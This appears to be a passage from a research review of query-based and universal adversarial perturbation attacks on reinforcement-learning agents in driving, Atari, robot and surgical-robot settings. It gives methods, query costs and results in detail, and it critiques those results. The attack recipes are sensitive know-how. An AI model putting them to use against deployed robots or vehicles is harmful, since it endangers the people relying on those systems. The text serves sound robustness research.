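The drawback is that an observation with d coordinates takes 2d queries. Hopper, the simulated robot with 11 inputs, would need only 22 per step. A picture of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 positions and needs 14,112 queries, so attacking 500 frames takes about seven million. This count seems to treat each pixel position as a single coordinate, but the driving agent's network takes 12 such grids at once, presumably four frames in three colours. Estimating all 84,672 inputs separately would need 169,344 queries per observation.

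### Searching near the pixels that matter

To reduce the cost, Xiao and colleagues estimate the slopes of only some pixels. In their adaptive sampling method, the attacker

1. picks some pixels at random and estimates their slopes;
2. keeps the pixels whose slope is at least θ in size;
3. estimates the slopes of those pixels' neighbours;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 on the neighbours for a set number of iterations.

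Every pixel that the search doesn't reach gets a slope of zero, and FGSM leaves it unchanged.

The method assumes that pixels with large slopes are close together, which is reasonable for a network that processes an image in patches. If one pixel on the edge of the road affects the choice of action, the next one probably does too. Xiao and colleagues prove that the search finds important pixels at a higher rate than random sampling does if two conditions hold. The slope must not change by more than a fixed amount from one pixel to the next, and the neighbour of a barely important pixel must be important more often than a random pixel is.

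That condition is easy to meet, but the guarantee is weak. It doesn't specify what share of the important pixels the search will find, and the search can miss a cluster if the initial random sample does. This is more likely because only the next coordinate in the list counts as a neighbour. If the list runs through the picture row by row, the search can only move along a row in one direction.

### Results on the driving simulator

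The victim is a DQN agent that drives in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Its nine actions combine steering left, right or straight ahead with accelerating, braking or neither. Xiao and colleagues measured the total reward over the first 500 frames, using a budget of ε = 0.05, or about 13 grey levels.

| Attack on every frame | Queries per frame | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 571.4 |
| white-box FGSM | – | 5.8 |
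| FGSM on a surrogate | 0 | 45.2 |
| finite differences, all pixels | 14,112 | 11.9 |
| adaptive sampling, 10 iterations | about 1,230 | 220.6 |
| adaptive sampling, 20 iterations | about 2,040 | 89.8 |
| adaptive sampling, 40 iterations | about 3,510 | 43.2 |

With enough queries, an attacker without the weights can do almost as much damage as one who has them. But 40 iterations of adaptive sampling, or about 1.8 million queries over the 500 frames, did only as much damage as a surrogate that needed no queries. Queries are therefore most useful to an attacker who can't train a surrogate, or whose surrogate transfers poorly. Transfer was probably easy in this experiment, because the two network designs that Xiao and colleagues describe for the driving task differ by a single layer.

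A larger perturbation budget ε can make up for a poor gradient estimate. With ε = 0.1, ten iterations of adaptive sampling cut the reward to 22.3, which is lower than the reward after 40 iterations with ε = 0.05.

The comparison with the white-box attack only partly measures how accurate the estimated gradient is, because the two attacks have different objectives. Xiao and colleagues describe their white-box attack as a reproduction of the one by Huang and colleagues, which pushes the victim away from its preferred action, while their finite-difference attack pulls it towards the worst one. The second objective may well be more harmful, which would hide some of the effectiveness lost by estimating the gradient. They also give no error ranges for the rewards, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

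Full finite differences came close to the white-box attack in Pong, in the racing game Enduro and on Hopper, at budgets of ε = 0.005 and 0.01. HalfCheetah was an exception at ε = 0.005, where the return fell from 8,257 to 3,448 under the white-box attack and to 2,150 under the surrogate-based attack, but only to 6,174 with finite differences. At ε = 0.01, all three attacks reduced the return to between 980 and 1,274.

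### One estimate for many frames

Successive camera frames look alike, so a perturbation that works on one may work on the next. Xiao and colleagues let the car drive undisturbed for k frames, estimated the gradient on each, averaged the estimates, and added the resulting perturbation to every later frame. With k = 10 and ε = 0.05, the reward was 9.4, slightly lower than when they estimated a new gradient for every frame. This reduces the number of queries for the whole drive from seven million to about 141,000.

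The baseline was random noise, added after the same number of undisturbed frames. The reward was 581.7 with k = 10 and 604.2 with k = 60, both slightly above the undisturbed 571.4. Doubling the budget to 0.1 made no difference. Unlike in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the damage clearly comes from the estimated gradient and not from disturbance alone. The driving agent also tolerated noise better than the Pong agent that Kos and Song attacked.

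The attacker can save more queries by estimating the gradient on only a fifth of the first k frames, but the choice of frames matters a great deal. With k = 60, a perturbation computed from the 12 frames with the most widely spread Q-values cut the reward to 30.3, close to the 27.4 reached with all 60 frames. A perturbation from the 12 frames with the most similar Q-values left it at 302.5. With k = 10, two frames were too few under either selection, with rewards of 400.8 and 571.6.

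A wrong action lowers the return more when the Q-values are widely spread, which is why some attackers use the spread to time their attacks. Xiao and colleagues prove that attacking a frame with a higher variance of Q-values lowers the return more, assuming that the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value is also larger. A higher variance doesn't always come with a larger gap. Q-values of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a variance of 0.33 and a gap of 1, while 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0 have a lower variance, 0.24, and a larger gap, 1.2.

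The proof also concerns which frames to perturb, whereas in the experiment the attacker uses the selected frames only to obtain the gradient and then perturbs all the later ones. A likely explanation for the experimental result is that the gradient from a frame where the agent has a clear preference shows which parts of the image its decisions depend on. When the agent is nearly indifferent, the gradient may mostly reflect small differences between Q-values that have little to do with driving well.

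Xiao and colleagues combined both savings by using adaptive sampling on the 12 selected frames. With 100 iterations, or about 5,900 queries per frame, the reward fell to 28.7, and the whole attack took roughly 71,000 queries. With 40 iterations it fell only to 334.4, although 40 iterations had been plenty when the attacker made a new estimate for every frame. A fixed perturbation apparently has to be more accurate, because it must work on frames that the attacker never measured. The combined attack was also less reliable on other tasks, and it did no damage on HalfCheetah with ε = 0.005.

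They also used this method to design a printed pattern for a small physical robot that could go forward, turn left or turn right in a walled playground. They optimised the pattern under random changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and position so that it would work despite errors in printing and placement. The estimated gradient was again nearly as good as the true one. Across 50 viewing angles, with the pattern directly in front of the robot, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 55% for a pattern computed from the weights. At four other positions, the success rates were 29–38% with the estimated gradient and 33–48% with the true one. They report no test with an ordinary printed picture, so it's unclear how often any unfamiliar object would have disrupted the robot's driving.

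### What the victim's answer must contain

Finite differences work only if a small change in the input produces a small change in the answer. Q-values and action probabilities meet this condition, but a bare choice between nine driving actions usually does not. The estimated slope is then zero, just as the exact gradient is for a DQN agent without the softmax. Research on image classifiers likewise distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the numbers behind an answer, from decision-based attacks, which use only the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes attacks of both kinds. A decision-based attacker has to make changes large enough to flip the decision and then try to shrink them.

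Hiding the scores protects a robot less if its actions are continuous, such as the forces applied at its joints, because almost any change in the input shifts them slightly. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) exploits this to attack vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The attacker sees only the sequence of movements the model outputs, and measures its squared distance from a sequence they want the robot to carry out.

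Xiao and colleagues use a similar loss for Hopper and HalfCheetah, but they choose the target action by its Q-value. DDPG, the algorithm that trained those robots, learns the Q-values in a separate network that the robots don't need after training. An attacker who queries the finished controller would therefore see the actions but not the Q-values, and would have to choose the target another way.

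### A copy of the agent, or a pause

A live agent acts on each observation and moves on to the next, so an attacker who wants to test 14,112 versions of one frame needs a way to query the agent repeatedly about the same moment. The attacker could use a separate copy of the agent, such as a program bought from the manufacturer, or an online service that answers requests without affecting the car. Otherwise, the attacker has to pause the environment, which is easy in a simulator but impossible on a road. At 15 decisions a second, sending all the queries for one frame to the live agent would take about 16 minutes, and the first wrong action might cause a crash.

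An attacker who has a copy of the agent to query still has little time. Xiao and colleagues rate full finite differences as too slow for real-time use, adaptive sampling as slow, and the version that reuses one perturbation as fast enough. The last rating is true only once the perturbation is ready. Preparing it from ten frames with full finite differences takes 141,000 queries. At a thousand queries a second, this would take over two minutes, or more than 2,000 frames at 15 frames a second, but the experiment lasted only 500 frames. The results therefore probably assume that the simulator pauses while the attacker makes the queries. A real attacker could use a faster copy, start the attack later in the drive, or prepare the perturbation on an earlier drive, though it might not work on the later one.

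### Changing every pixel at once

Another way to save queries is to change all the coordinates together. In simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), the attacker draws a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and computes

g = { [ L(o + h·v) − L(o − h·v) ] / 2h } · v.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that estimating the slope along one random direction v takes two queries, however many coordinates there are. But a single estimate contains very little information, because on an 84 by 84 picture v typically has a cosine of only about 0.012 with the true gradient. The one advantage over random noise is that the attacker learns whether to add v or subtract it.

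Averaging N estimates raises the cosine to roughly √(N/(N + d)). For 7,056 pixels, 140 queries give a cosine of about 0.1 and 4,700 give about 0.5. With 14,112 queries it is about 0.7, but the attacker could use the same number of queries to measure every pixel separately and get almost exactly the true gradient. SPSA is therefore a good choice for an attacker who can make only a few hundred queries and will accept part of the effect.

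Attackers average a small batch of estimates, take a small step and repeat, so errors partly cancel over many steps. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) used this approach on image classifiers and compared SPSA with two other gradient-free methods. It found SPSA reliable but called the choice of method "relatively unimportant".

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses SPSA against vision-language-action models. It optimises a pattern in a simulator under random rotations, shifts and resizing, alternating between several models and tasks so that the pattern works on all of them. The pattern stays fixed during the attack, so the attacker makes all the queries beforehand and doesn't have to pause the robot.

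### A few pixels found by genetic search

An attacker can also skip the gradient and search directly for a perturbation that changes the action. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, did this by changing between one and ten pixels, each to any brightness. Their attacker reads the victim's action probabilities, or a softmax of the Q-values for a DQN agent. Each candidate perturbation gets the score

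D = (highest probability of any other action) − (probability of the original action).

If the original action has a probability of 0.5 and the next best has 0.3, then D = −0.2. As soon as D is positive, the victim chooses a different action and the search stops. A score based on the overall change in the probabilities wouldn't guarantee a different action.

The search is a genetic algorithm with a population of ten candidates. In each generation, it keeps the best two and replaces the rest by combining and randomly altering candidates. It stops after at most 400 evaluations. Qu and colleagues choose which frames to attack using the entropy of the action probabilities, which is low when the victim strongly prefers one action, as in Pong when the ball is close to the paddle. Computing the entropy takes only one query per frame, as does computing the spread of Q-values.

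They attacked agents trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR on six Atari games. In most of the games, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to defeat the agents almost completely. In Breakout, changing a single pixel cut the score of all four agents by more than half. The Breakout DQN agent scored 13.7 instead of 224 when they changed one pixel in an average of six frames out of 535. Under the limits they set, such an attack takes fewer than 3,000 queries for the whole game, while the effective attack on the driving agent that used the fewest queries took about 71,000.

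This requires allowing a perturbation of unlimited size at the chosen pixel. On a real camera, the perturbation would also have to hit that exact pixel at the right moment. Qu and colleagues did not compare their search with 400 random guesses, so the genetic algorithm may contribute little to the success. Surrogate-based attacks also showed that Breakout agents are easy to fool in other ways.

Reusing perturbations helped here too. A search that started with the perturbation from the previously attacked frame usually succeeded much sooner, and sometimes the old perturbation worked without any search. *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice* (2024) later used this attack as a test problem for optimisation methods that reuse earlier solutions, partly because there is so little time to search on each frame.

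### Paying for the queries in advance

All these searches start over, or almost start over, with each new frame. Schott and colleagues contrast this with training an attacker once and then using it to perturb any observation.

Yu and Sun trained such an attacker to generate natural-looking screens. One network compresses the true screen into a short list of features and adds a learned disturbance to them, and a second network, the generator, turns the result back into a screen. The victim plays on the generated screen, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's. A third network learns to tell true screens from generated ones, which trains the generator to make them look alike. Training also pushes the victim towards the action it ranks lowest, so the attacker must see the victim's ranking of actions, but not its weights.

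Training took 800,000 steps. At each step, the attacker queries the victim once on the true screen to find its worst action and once on the altered screen, for a total of about 1.6 million queries. After training, it needs no queries. The table compares the resulting scores with those of the strongest transferred attack and the strongest white-box FGSM attack that Yu and Sun tested. The victims were A3C agents, and the surrogates had different network designs.

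| Game | Undisturbed | Best transferred attack | Generated screens | White-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.8 | 44.4 | 38.2 | 18.9 |
| Pong | 20.6 | 19.5 | −12.1 | −21.0 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,890 | 1,767 | 440 |

On average, the generated screens also differed less from the true ones than those of the other attacks did. The advantage over transfer was small in Breakout and Chopper Command but large in Pong, because the transferred attacks failed there. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reports that FGSM failed in Pong too, also with surrogates whose design differed from the target's. When Xiao and colleagues used two Pong networks that differed only in the number of filters, the surrogate attack did as much damage as the white-box attack, though at a larger budget. This makes it more likely that a difference in network design stops transfer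 in Pong.

The Pong result may be fragile. When Yu and Sun removed the part of the training that targets the worst action, the attack did almost no harm. The same happened when they removed the part that keeps the change to the screen small, although this should have made the attack stronger, if anything. Training may succeed on some runs and fail on others. The results also contain at least one error, a white-box Pong score of −22, which is below the lowest possible score of −21.

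*SEBA*, from 2025, needs about half as many queries. It trains a generator using learned models of the environment and of future reward. For simulated robots that act on camera images, training takes 800,000 queries to the victim and 160,000 steps in the real environment. Two older attacks trained by reinforcement learning needed four million of each. For Atari agents, *SEBA* uses half as many queries and steps as for the robots.

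*SEBA* cut the return of a running robot from 859 to 2 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, or eight grey levels. Two random-search methods from image classification, SimBA and Square Attack, cut it to 52 and 183. In Pong, though, *SEBA* lowered the score only from 21 to 3, while the strongest white-box attack lowered it to −21.

Training in advance saves queries only if the attack lasts long enough. SimBA needs 400 queries per frame and Square Attack needs 202, so they reach the 800,000 queries used for training after 2,000 and about 4,000 frames, respectively. For a shorter attack, searching frame by frame takes fewer queries in total, but the attacker must be able to send them all to a copy of the victim or pause the victim at every frame.

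*SEBA* may also let an attacker avoid both the copy and the pause. Without the simulated environment, it did about as much damage but needed 800,000 real steps, as many as its queries to the victim. In principle, an attacker could then make each query by perturbing the live agent's next observation and watching what it does. At 15 decisions a second, this would take about 15 hours. The attacker would also have to see the rewards, and the operator would have to not notice the agent's performance getting steadily worse.

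## One perturbation for every state

Xiao and colleagues' attack on the driving agent reused one perturbation for hundreds of frames, but the attacker had to compute a new one on every drive. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) did all the computation before the attack. Their attacker records one episode, computes a universal perturbation from it, and adds that perturbation to every observation in later episodes.

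This attack is universal but not black-box, because it uses the victim's weights. Tekgul and colleagues compute the perturbation on what they call a proxy agent, but its network is an exact copy of the victim's, unlike the proxies that an eavesdropper trains. An attacker without the weights would have to compute the perturbation on a surrogate and rely on transfer.

### Flipping one observation after another

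The method comes from image classification. The attacker first discards the recorded observations in which the choice of action matters little. To do this, they pass the Q-values for each observation through a softmax and keep the observation if the variance of the result is at least the average for the episode. They then start with a perturbation r of zero and go through the remaining observations, doing the following for each:

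1. add r to the observation and check whether the victim's preferred action changes;
2. if it does, move on to the next observation;
3. if it doesn't, find the smallest further change Δr that makes it change;
4. add Δr to r and clip every coordinate to between −ε and +ε.

The attacker repeats the pass until r changes the action on 95% of the observations or a set number of passes is complete.

Step 3 uses DeepFool, an algorithm that treats the network as linear near the current input. Suppose the victim prefers action a, and b is the action that would take the smallest change to bring into the lead. Then

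Δr = [ (Q_a − Q_b) / ‖w‖² ] · w, where w = ∇Q_b − ∇Q_a.

The vector w is the direction in which action b's score rises fastest relative to action a's, and the fraction is the distance needed to make the two scores equal. Because the network isn't linear, DeepFool repeats the step until the action changes.

A hypothetical agent has two inputs, action a leads action b by 1.0, and w = (3, 4). The smallest change that closes the gap is (0.12, 0.16), since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. If ε is 0.15, clipping reduces the second number to 0.15 and leaves a ahead by 0.04. The next pass can make up the difference by pushing the first input further. Another reason to make several passes is that a change that flips the action on one observation can undo the flip on another.

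*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) uses the same loop to attack a network intrusion detector trained by reinforcement learning. It also updates the perturbation only on inputs where the perturbation does not yet change the detector's decision, but it replaces the DeepFool step with a different gradient calculation.

The method is less clear for PPO and A2C agents, which don't learn Q-values. Tekgul and colleagues' attacker copies the agent's network that estimates the value of a state and, according to the paper, calculates that value for each action. But this network takes no action as input, and the paper doesn't explain how it can rank actions.

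### Four patterns or one

Tekgul and colleagues' first version of the attack, UAP-S, computes a separate pattern for each of the four positions in an Atari agent's stack of frames. The second, UAP-O, uses the same pattern for all four. To find it, the attacker averages w over the four frames at each DeepFool step.

The single pattern is more limited. A network can detect motion by comparing frames, so its gradient for a pixel may be positive in the newest frame and negative in the one before. Averaging the gradient across frames cancels these opposite values, and a pattern that never changes can't imitate movement.

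The advantage of UAP-O's single pattern is that the attacker doesn't need to know where a frame will end up in the stack. The agents, as described by Tekgul and colleagues, seem to use four new frames for each decision, so an attacker who knows where each group begins can add a different pattern for each position. In many Atari agents, however, each new frame pushes out only the oldest one, and the other three move back one place. A frame that enters with the pattern for the newest position then carries it into the other three positions, which need different patterns.

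### Results in games and on simulated robots

Tekgul and colleagues attacked DQN, PPO and A2C agents in Breakout, Pong and Freeway. They report that with ε = 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels, all the attacks destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway. Random noise within the same limits caused no significant drop. With ε = 0.004, about one grey level, UAP-S cut the return by more than half for every agent in every game.

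The table shows the DQN agents' average returns over ten episodes with ε = 0.01, and the computing times for the Pong agent. The two averaged-gradient attacks apply FGSM to the mean gradient over several observations. Xiao and colleagues' method collects these observations at the start of each episode, while the other attack takes them from the recorded episode.

| Attack | Preparation | Time during play | Pong | Freeway |
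|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM on each observation | – | 1.3 ms per observation | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| averaged gradient, each episode | – | 5.3 s per episode | −20.0 | 2.0 |
| averaged gradient, recorded episode | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms per observation | −21.0 | 0.5 |
| UAP-S | 36 s | 0.027 ms per observation | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | 138 s | 0.027 ms per observation | −19.8 | 4.0 |

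In Pong, every attack brought the score to the minimum or close to it, so the results can't be used to rank them. In Freeway, the averaged gradient from a recorded episode did more harm than either version of the DeepFool search and took much less preparation. Tekgul and colleagues think averaging works because the frames of a game are so alike. On varied photographs, an averaged-gradient perturbation changed an image classifier's answer at most 30% of the time, compared with 78% for the search method. The search also produced smaller perturbations in the games at the same ε, because it adds only enough to change the action.

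Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin had less success with an averaged gradient in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*. They attacked DQN and Rainbow agents in Space Invaders with one constant mask, computed from a single episode. When they capped the mask's Euclidean length, an average change of about one grey level per pixel was enough to make Rainbow play no better than at random, and about two were enough for DQN. But when they moved every pixel by the same amount, as FGSM does, the mask was ineffective even at three grey levels, a larger change than the one that worked for Tekgul and colleagues. The difference may come from the game, or from Hussenot and colleagues computing the gradient for the newest frame only. Taking the sign of an average also gives full weight to pixels whose gradients nearly cancel over the episode, while capping the length does not.

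Tekgul and colleagues also attacked the PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained on the simulated robots Walker2d and Humanoid. These agents act on a single set of sensor readings rather than a stack, so the two versions of the attack are the same. The attacker looks for a perturbation that lowers the agent's estimate of the state's value. FGSM did the most harm on Humanoid, while the universal perturbation did more harm than FGSM on Walker2d once ε reached 0.12. All the attacks needed an ε of about 0.2 to be effective. Since a lower value estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a worse action, Tekgul and colleagues suggest targeting the policy's action probabilities instead, which might work at a smaller ε.

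More recent agents may be harder to defeat with a fixed perturbation. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested one on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and acts on a running memory of what it has seen. They also had the agent's weights, and their perturbation budget of 24/255 was about nine times the one that defeated the Atari agents. The return fell from 952 to 731 in a walking task, from 21 to 18 in Pong, and from 10.1 to 7.1 in the survival game Crafter. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent's memory dilutes changes to individual frames. This explains the weakness of attacks that change from frame to frame better than it explains the weakness of a fixed pattern, which is present in every frame. In the walking task, the fixed perturbation did more harm than the four older attacks that compute a new perturbation for every frame.

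Other differences could explain part of the weak result. Wang and colleagues describe a version of the attack that follows averaged gradients, without the DeepFool search or the selection of important observations. They also started the attack 200 steps into each episode and averaged over only five episodes.

### Sixty frames a second

Atari games run at 60 frames a second, which leaves 16.7 milliseconds between frames. Tekgul and colleagues subtract the victim's response time and allow the attacker about 16 ms. Adding a stored universal perturbation takes 0.027 ms. Computing one with FGSM takes 1.3 ms for the DQN agent in Pong and 2.1 ms for the other two agents, an average of about 1.8 ms. Adding the stored perturbation is almost 70 times faster, but both methods fit within the time limit.

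Xiao and colleagues' original method takes five to seven seconds to compute the averaged gradient in Pong, so the attacker has to pause the game or let about 100 decisions pass before attacking.

Tekgul and colleagues object to FGSM because it perturbs all four frames in the stack. The attacker can't compute the perturbation until the newest frame arrives, and by then the agent has stored the other three unaltered. The attacker would have to overwrite them in the agent's memory, and someone able to do that could replace the frames entirely instead of perturbing them subtly. A universal perturbation is computed beforehand, so the attacker can add it to each frame before the agent stores it.

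Overwriting stored frames can also break the perturbation budget. Hussenot and colleagues point out that an attacker who perturbs the whole stack at every decision may change the same frame several times, and the total change can exceed ε.

But FGSM doesn't need access to the agent's memory if the attacker computes the gradient for the newest frame alone. Hussenot and colleagues did this in Space Invaders and reduced both DQN and Rainbow to the level of random play with an average change of at most 0.2 grey levels per pixel. Frame memory therefore rules out the usual form of FGSM, but not every attack that computes a new perturbation for each frame. The remaining advantage of a universal perturbation is that the attacker doesn't need to see the frames or run a copy of the victim's network during the attack.

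That advantage is greater when the victim is a large network and the attack takes many steps. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked three surgical-robot policies that had learned from human demonstrations and worked on artificial tissue. With access to the weights, PGD took about 0.1 seconds per image against one policy and between three and five seconds against the other two. Applying a fixed perturbation took 0.1 ms.

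Averaged over the three policies and two tasks, the robot succeeded 72% of the time undisturbed, 67% under random noise and 28% under the fixed perturbation. It never succeeded under PGD, but PGD also visibly slowed the video. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings and pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. They took an average of 1.8 seconds under PGD and 6.3 seconds under the fixed perturbation.

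Tekgul and colleagues added their perturbations to frames that the agent had already converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. An attacker who controls only the video link would have to alter the full-size colour picture so that the intended perturbation remains after these steps. This is probably possible, since the steps are simple, but they didn't test it.

### One mask for each action

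A single universal perturbation can make an agent play badly, but it can't direct the agent step by step. In *CopyCAT* (2020), Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin computed a separate perturbation for each action the victim can take. By choosing among these perturbations at each step, the attacker can make the victim follow a policy of the attacker's choice.

The attacker records 10,000 observations of the victim at play. For each action a, they then use gradient steps on small batches of these observations to find the mask δ_a that maximises the average of

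log π( a | newest frame + δ_a, earlier frames ) − α‖δ_a‖²,

with no pixel of δ_a larger than ε. The first term makes the victim more likely to choose a, whatever is on the screen. The second favours masks with a small Euclidean length, and α sets how strongly. (The paper prints a plus sign before this term, which would favour large masks and is presumably a slip.)

During the attack, a second policy, the target policy, takes the true screen as input and chooses an action. The attacker adds the mask for that action to the newest frame and passes the result to the victim. With CopyCAT, the attacker therefore has to see the game as it happens, unlike in an attack with a single perturbation, but computes no gradients during play. The attacker can read the victim's weights but can't write to its memory.

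The masks have to work under conditions they were not optimised for. They are optimised on stacks whose earlier frames are clean, but during the attack those frames carry earlier masks, often for different actions. The attack can also lead the victim into situations missing from the recordings.

To test whether the attacker could control the victim, Hussenot and colleagues made DQN agents follow a higher-scoring Rainbow agent. A victim whose score rose to Rainbow's was probably playing as Rainbow would. They used Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, with five victims per game and 80 runs for each. At its strongest, with a budget of ε = 0.04 (about ten grey levels) and a small α, CopyCAT made the victims take the intended action more than 99% of the time, and their scores reached Rainbow's.

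With one setting, the victim took the intended action 85% of the time, but its score never reached Rainbow's. An FGSM attack on the newest frame, aimed at the same actions, succeeded at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders and didn't reach Rainbow's score in any of the three games.

A few fixed masks did better than a new FGSM perturbation for every frame, probably because they were optimised more. FGSM takes a single gradient step, while CopyCAT can take many because it computes its masks in advance. Targeted attacks on each frame also worked well when Hussenot and colleagues gave them several steps in their other paper. The victim's best returns nearly equalled Rainbow's average, and came when more than 95% of its actions matched Rainbow's. Computing masks in advance avoids this optimisation during play but makes the attack less precise. Schott and colleagues likewise rate universal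 perturbations and CopyCAT as less computationally demanding but less effective than attacks tailored to each observation.

Hussenot and colleagues also tried a black-box version of CopyCAT, in which the attacker has four surrogates trained with the victim's algorithm and can query the victim. For each action, the attacker computes 100 masks from different random starting points, randomly weighting the surrogates' predictions so that the masks don't depend too much on any one surrogate. The attacker then tests each mask on the victim, with randomly chosen masks on the three earlier frames, and keeps the one that most often produces the intended action. The attack worked in Air Raid, the only game with reported results, but less well than with masks computed from the victim's weights. The paper calls the results preliminary and doesn't report how the masks performed before this selection,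 so it's unclear how much of the success came from transfer alone.

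## How far a fixed perturbation carries across games, training runs and network designs

An attacker without the victim's weights has to compute a fixed perturbation on another policy and hope that it works on the victim. The other policy may come from a separate training run, have a different network design, or play a different game. Researchers have tried all three, and the results range from almost complete transfer to none.

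### One direction from one screen

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a perturbation on one randomly chosen screen and added it to every observation in other episodes. The agents were Double DQNs, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating Q-values, trained on six Atari games.

The perturbations came from two search methods. The Carlini-Wagner method looks for the shortest change, in Euclidean length, that makes the agent take a different action. The elastic-net method also penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the perturbation on fewer pixels. Korkmaz kept only the direction v of each result and gave it a standard length κ:

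s* = s′ + κ · v / ‖v‖₂,

where s′ is the victim's current observation. The length κ was small enough that Gaussian noise of the same length did almost no harm. The measure of harm was

impact = (normal score − attacked score) / (normal score − worst score),

where the worst score is what the agent gets by choosing the worst action in every state. An impact of 1 is therefore as bad as possible.

The table gives the impact of noise and of elastic-net perturbations. The last column gives the Carlini-Wagner result for "another game", meaning that the direction came from an agent trained on a different game, so the attacker used neither the victim's weights nor its task.

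| Game | Noise | New perturbation for each screen | One direction, same game | One direction, another game | Another game, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Road Runner | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| James Bond | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Time Pilot | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
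| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Transfer between games depends heavily on how the attacker computes the perturbation. With the elastic-net method, a direction from another game did at least 60% as much harm as one from the victim's own game. With the Carlini-Wagner method, directions from another game did no more harm than noise in three of the six games, including Crazy Climber, where a direction from the same game had an impact of 0.96.

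In every game except Time Pilot, one fixed elastic-net direction did at least as much harm as a new perturbation for every screen. This was because the fixed direction tended to push the agent towards the same action. In James Bond, that action stopped the agent from jumping far enough over obstacles, while new perturbations led to a different action each time. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the changes were to the same action, and the agent got stuck in a position that almost any other action would have freed it from.

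Korkmaz proves that this can happen in a linear policy, where action a has the score w_a·s and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Adding ε·w_b to the observation raises the score of action b by ε‖w_b‖². It raises any other action's score by less than α times as much, where α is below 1 and limits how similar the weights of different actions are. If no action ever leads b by more than d, the agent chooses b in every state once

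ε > d / [ (1 − α)‖w_b‖² ].

The score falls sharply if b is often a bad choice. A random perturbation of the same length has little effect when there are many inputs. The proof covers different states of one game, but it doesn't explain transfer to another game, where the victim has different weights.

Korkmaz attributes that transfer to fragile features in the games themselves, which agents learn to use whichever game they play. But Gaussian noise is a limited baseline because it covers the whole screen, while an elastic-net perturbation is concentrated on fewer pixels. Any concentrated pattern of the same length may confuse these networks. Shuffling the pixels of an elastic-net perturbation before adding it would test this.

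The choice of source game also matters. Korkmaz's main results give one cross-game impact per game without naming the source game, so the figures may not be typical of all pairings. A separate chart of the pairings shows that in half of the games, some direction from another game did about as much harm as the game's own direction, or more. Korkmaz reports in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the work, that how alike two games look is uncorrelated with how much damage carries over.

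### Other algorithms and networks in Korkmaz's tests

Korkmaz also concludes that these directions don't depend on the training algorithm or the network design, but the evidence is narrower. The only other algorithm tested was a version of Double DQN that Zhang and colleagues had designed to resist perturbations. Directions from an ordinary agent playing the same game had an impact of 1.00 on the resistant agent in Pong, 0.76 in Bank Heist and 0.40 in Road Runner. Directions from an ordinary agent playing another game had impacts of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.55 in the same three games. Noise never had an impact above 0.06.

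The test of network design used four versions of Double DQN in Pong, which covered only two designs, each trained with two ways of sampling past experience. One was the usual network and the other was a "dueling" network, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. A direction from one of the dueling agents had an impact of 1.00 on all four versions when it came from Pong and at least 0.97 when it came from another game.

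Korkmaz's result contrasts sharply with other results in Pong, where FGSM perturbations from surrogates with a different design had almost no effect. The usual and dueling designs process the image in much the same way and differ mainly in their final layers, so Korkmaz's test was probably easier. The elastic-net search may also produce perturbations that transfer better than those from a single FGSM step. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

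### Masks chosen not to transfer

In *FLARE*, Tekgul and Asokan (2023) wanted perturbations that don't transfer, so that an agent's owner could recognise stolen copies. A copy should respond to a well-chosen fixed perturbation, or mask, as the original does, while an agent that someone else trained for the same task should not.

To compute a mask r for a victim V, they also train five independent agents with the victim's algorithm and network design. They then look for the r that maximises

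L( π_V(s + r), a_V ) − mean over i of 1[a_V = a_i] · L( π_i(s + r), a_i ),

where a_V and a_i are the actions that the victim and independent agent i take on the clean screen s. Raising the victim's loss pushes it away from its own action. The subtracted part penalises masks that also push the independent agents away from theirs, but it counts only screens on which they agree with the victim. The search averages the gradient over 100 screens from one episode and uses a budget of ε = 0.05.

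Each candidate then has to pass a test on a full episode. Let δ be the share of screens on which the mask changes the victim's action, and let A_i be the share of masked screens on which the victim and agent i take the same action. The score is

δ · max over i of (1 − A_i).

Tekgul and Asokan accept a mask if δ is at least 0.8 and the score is at least 0.7.

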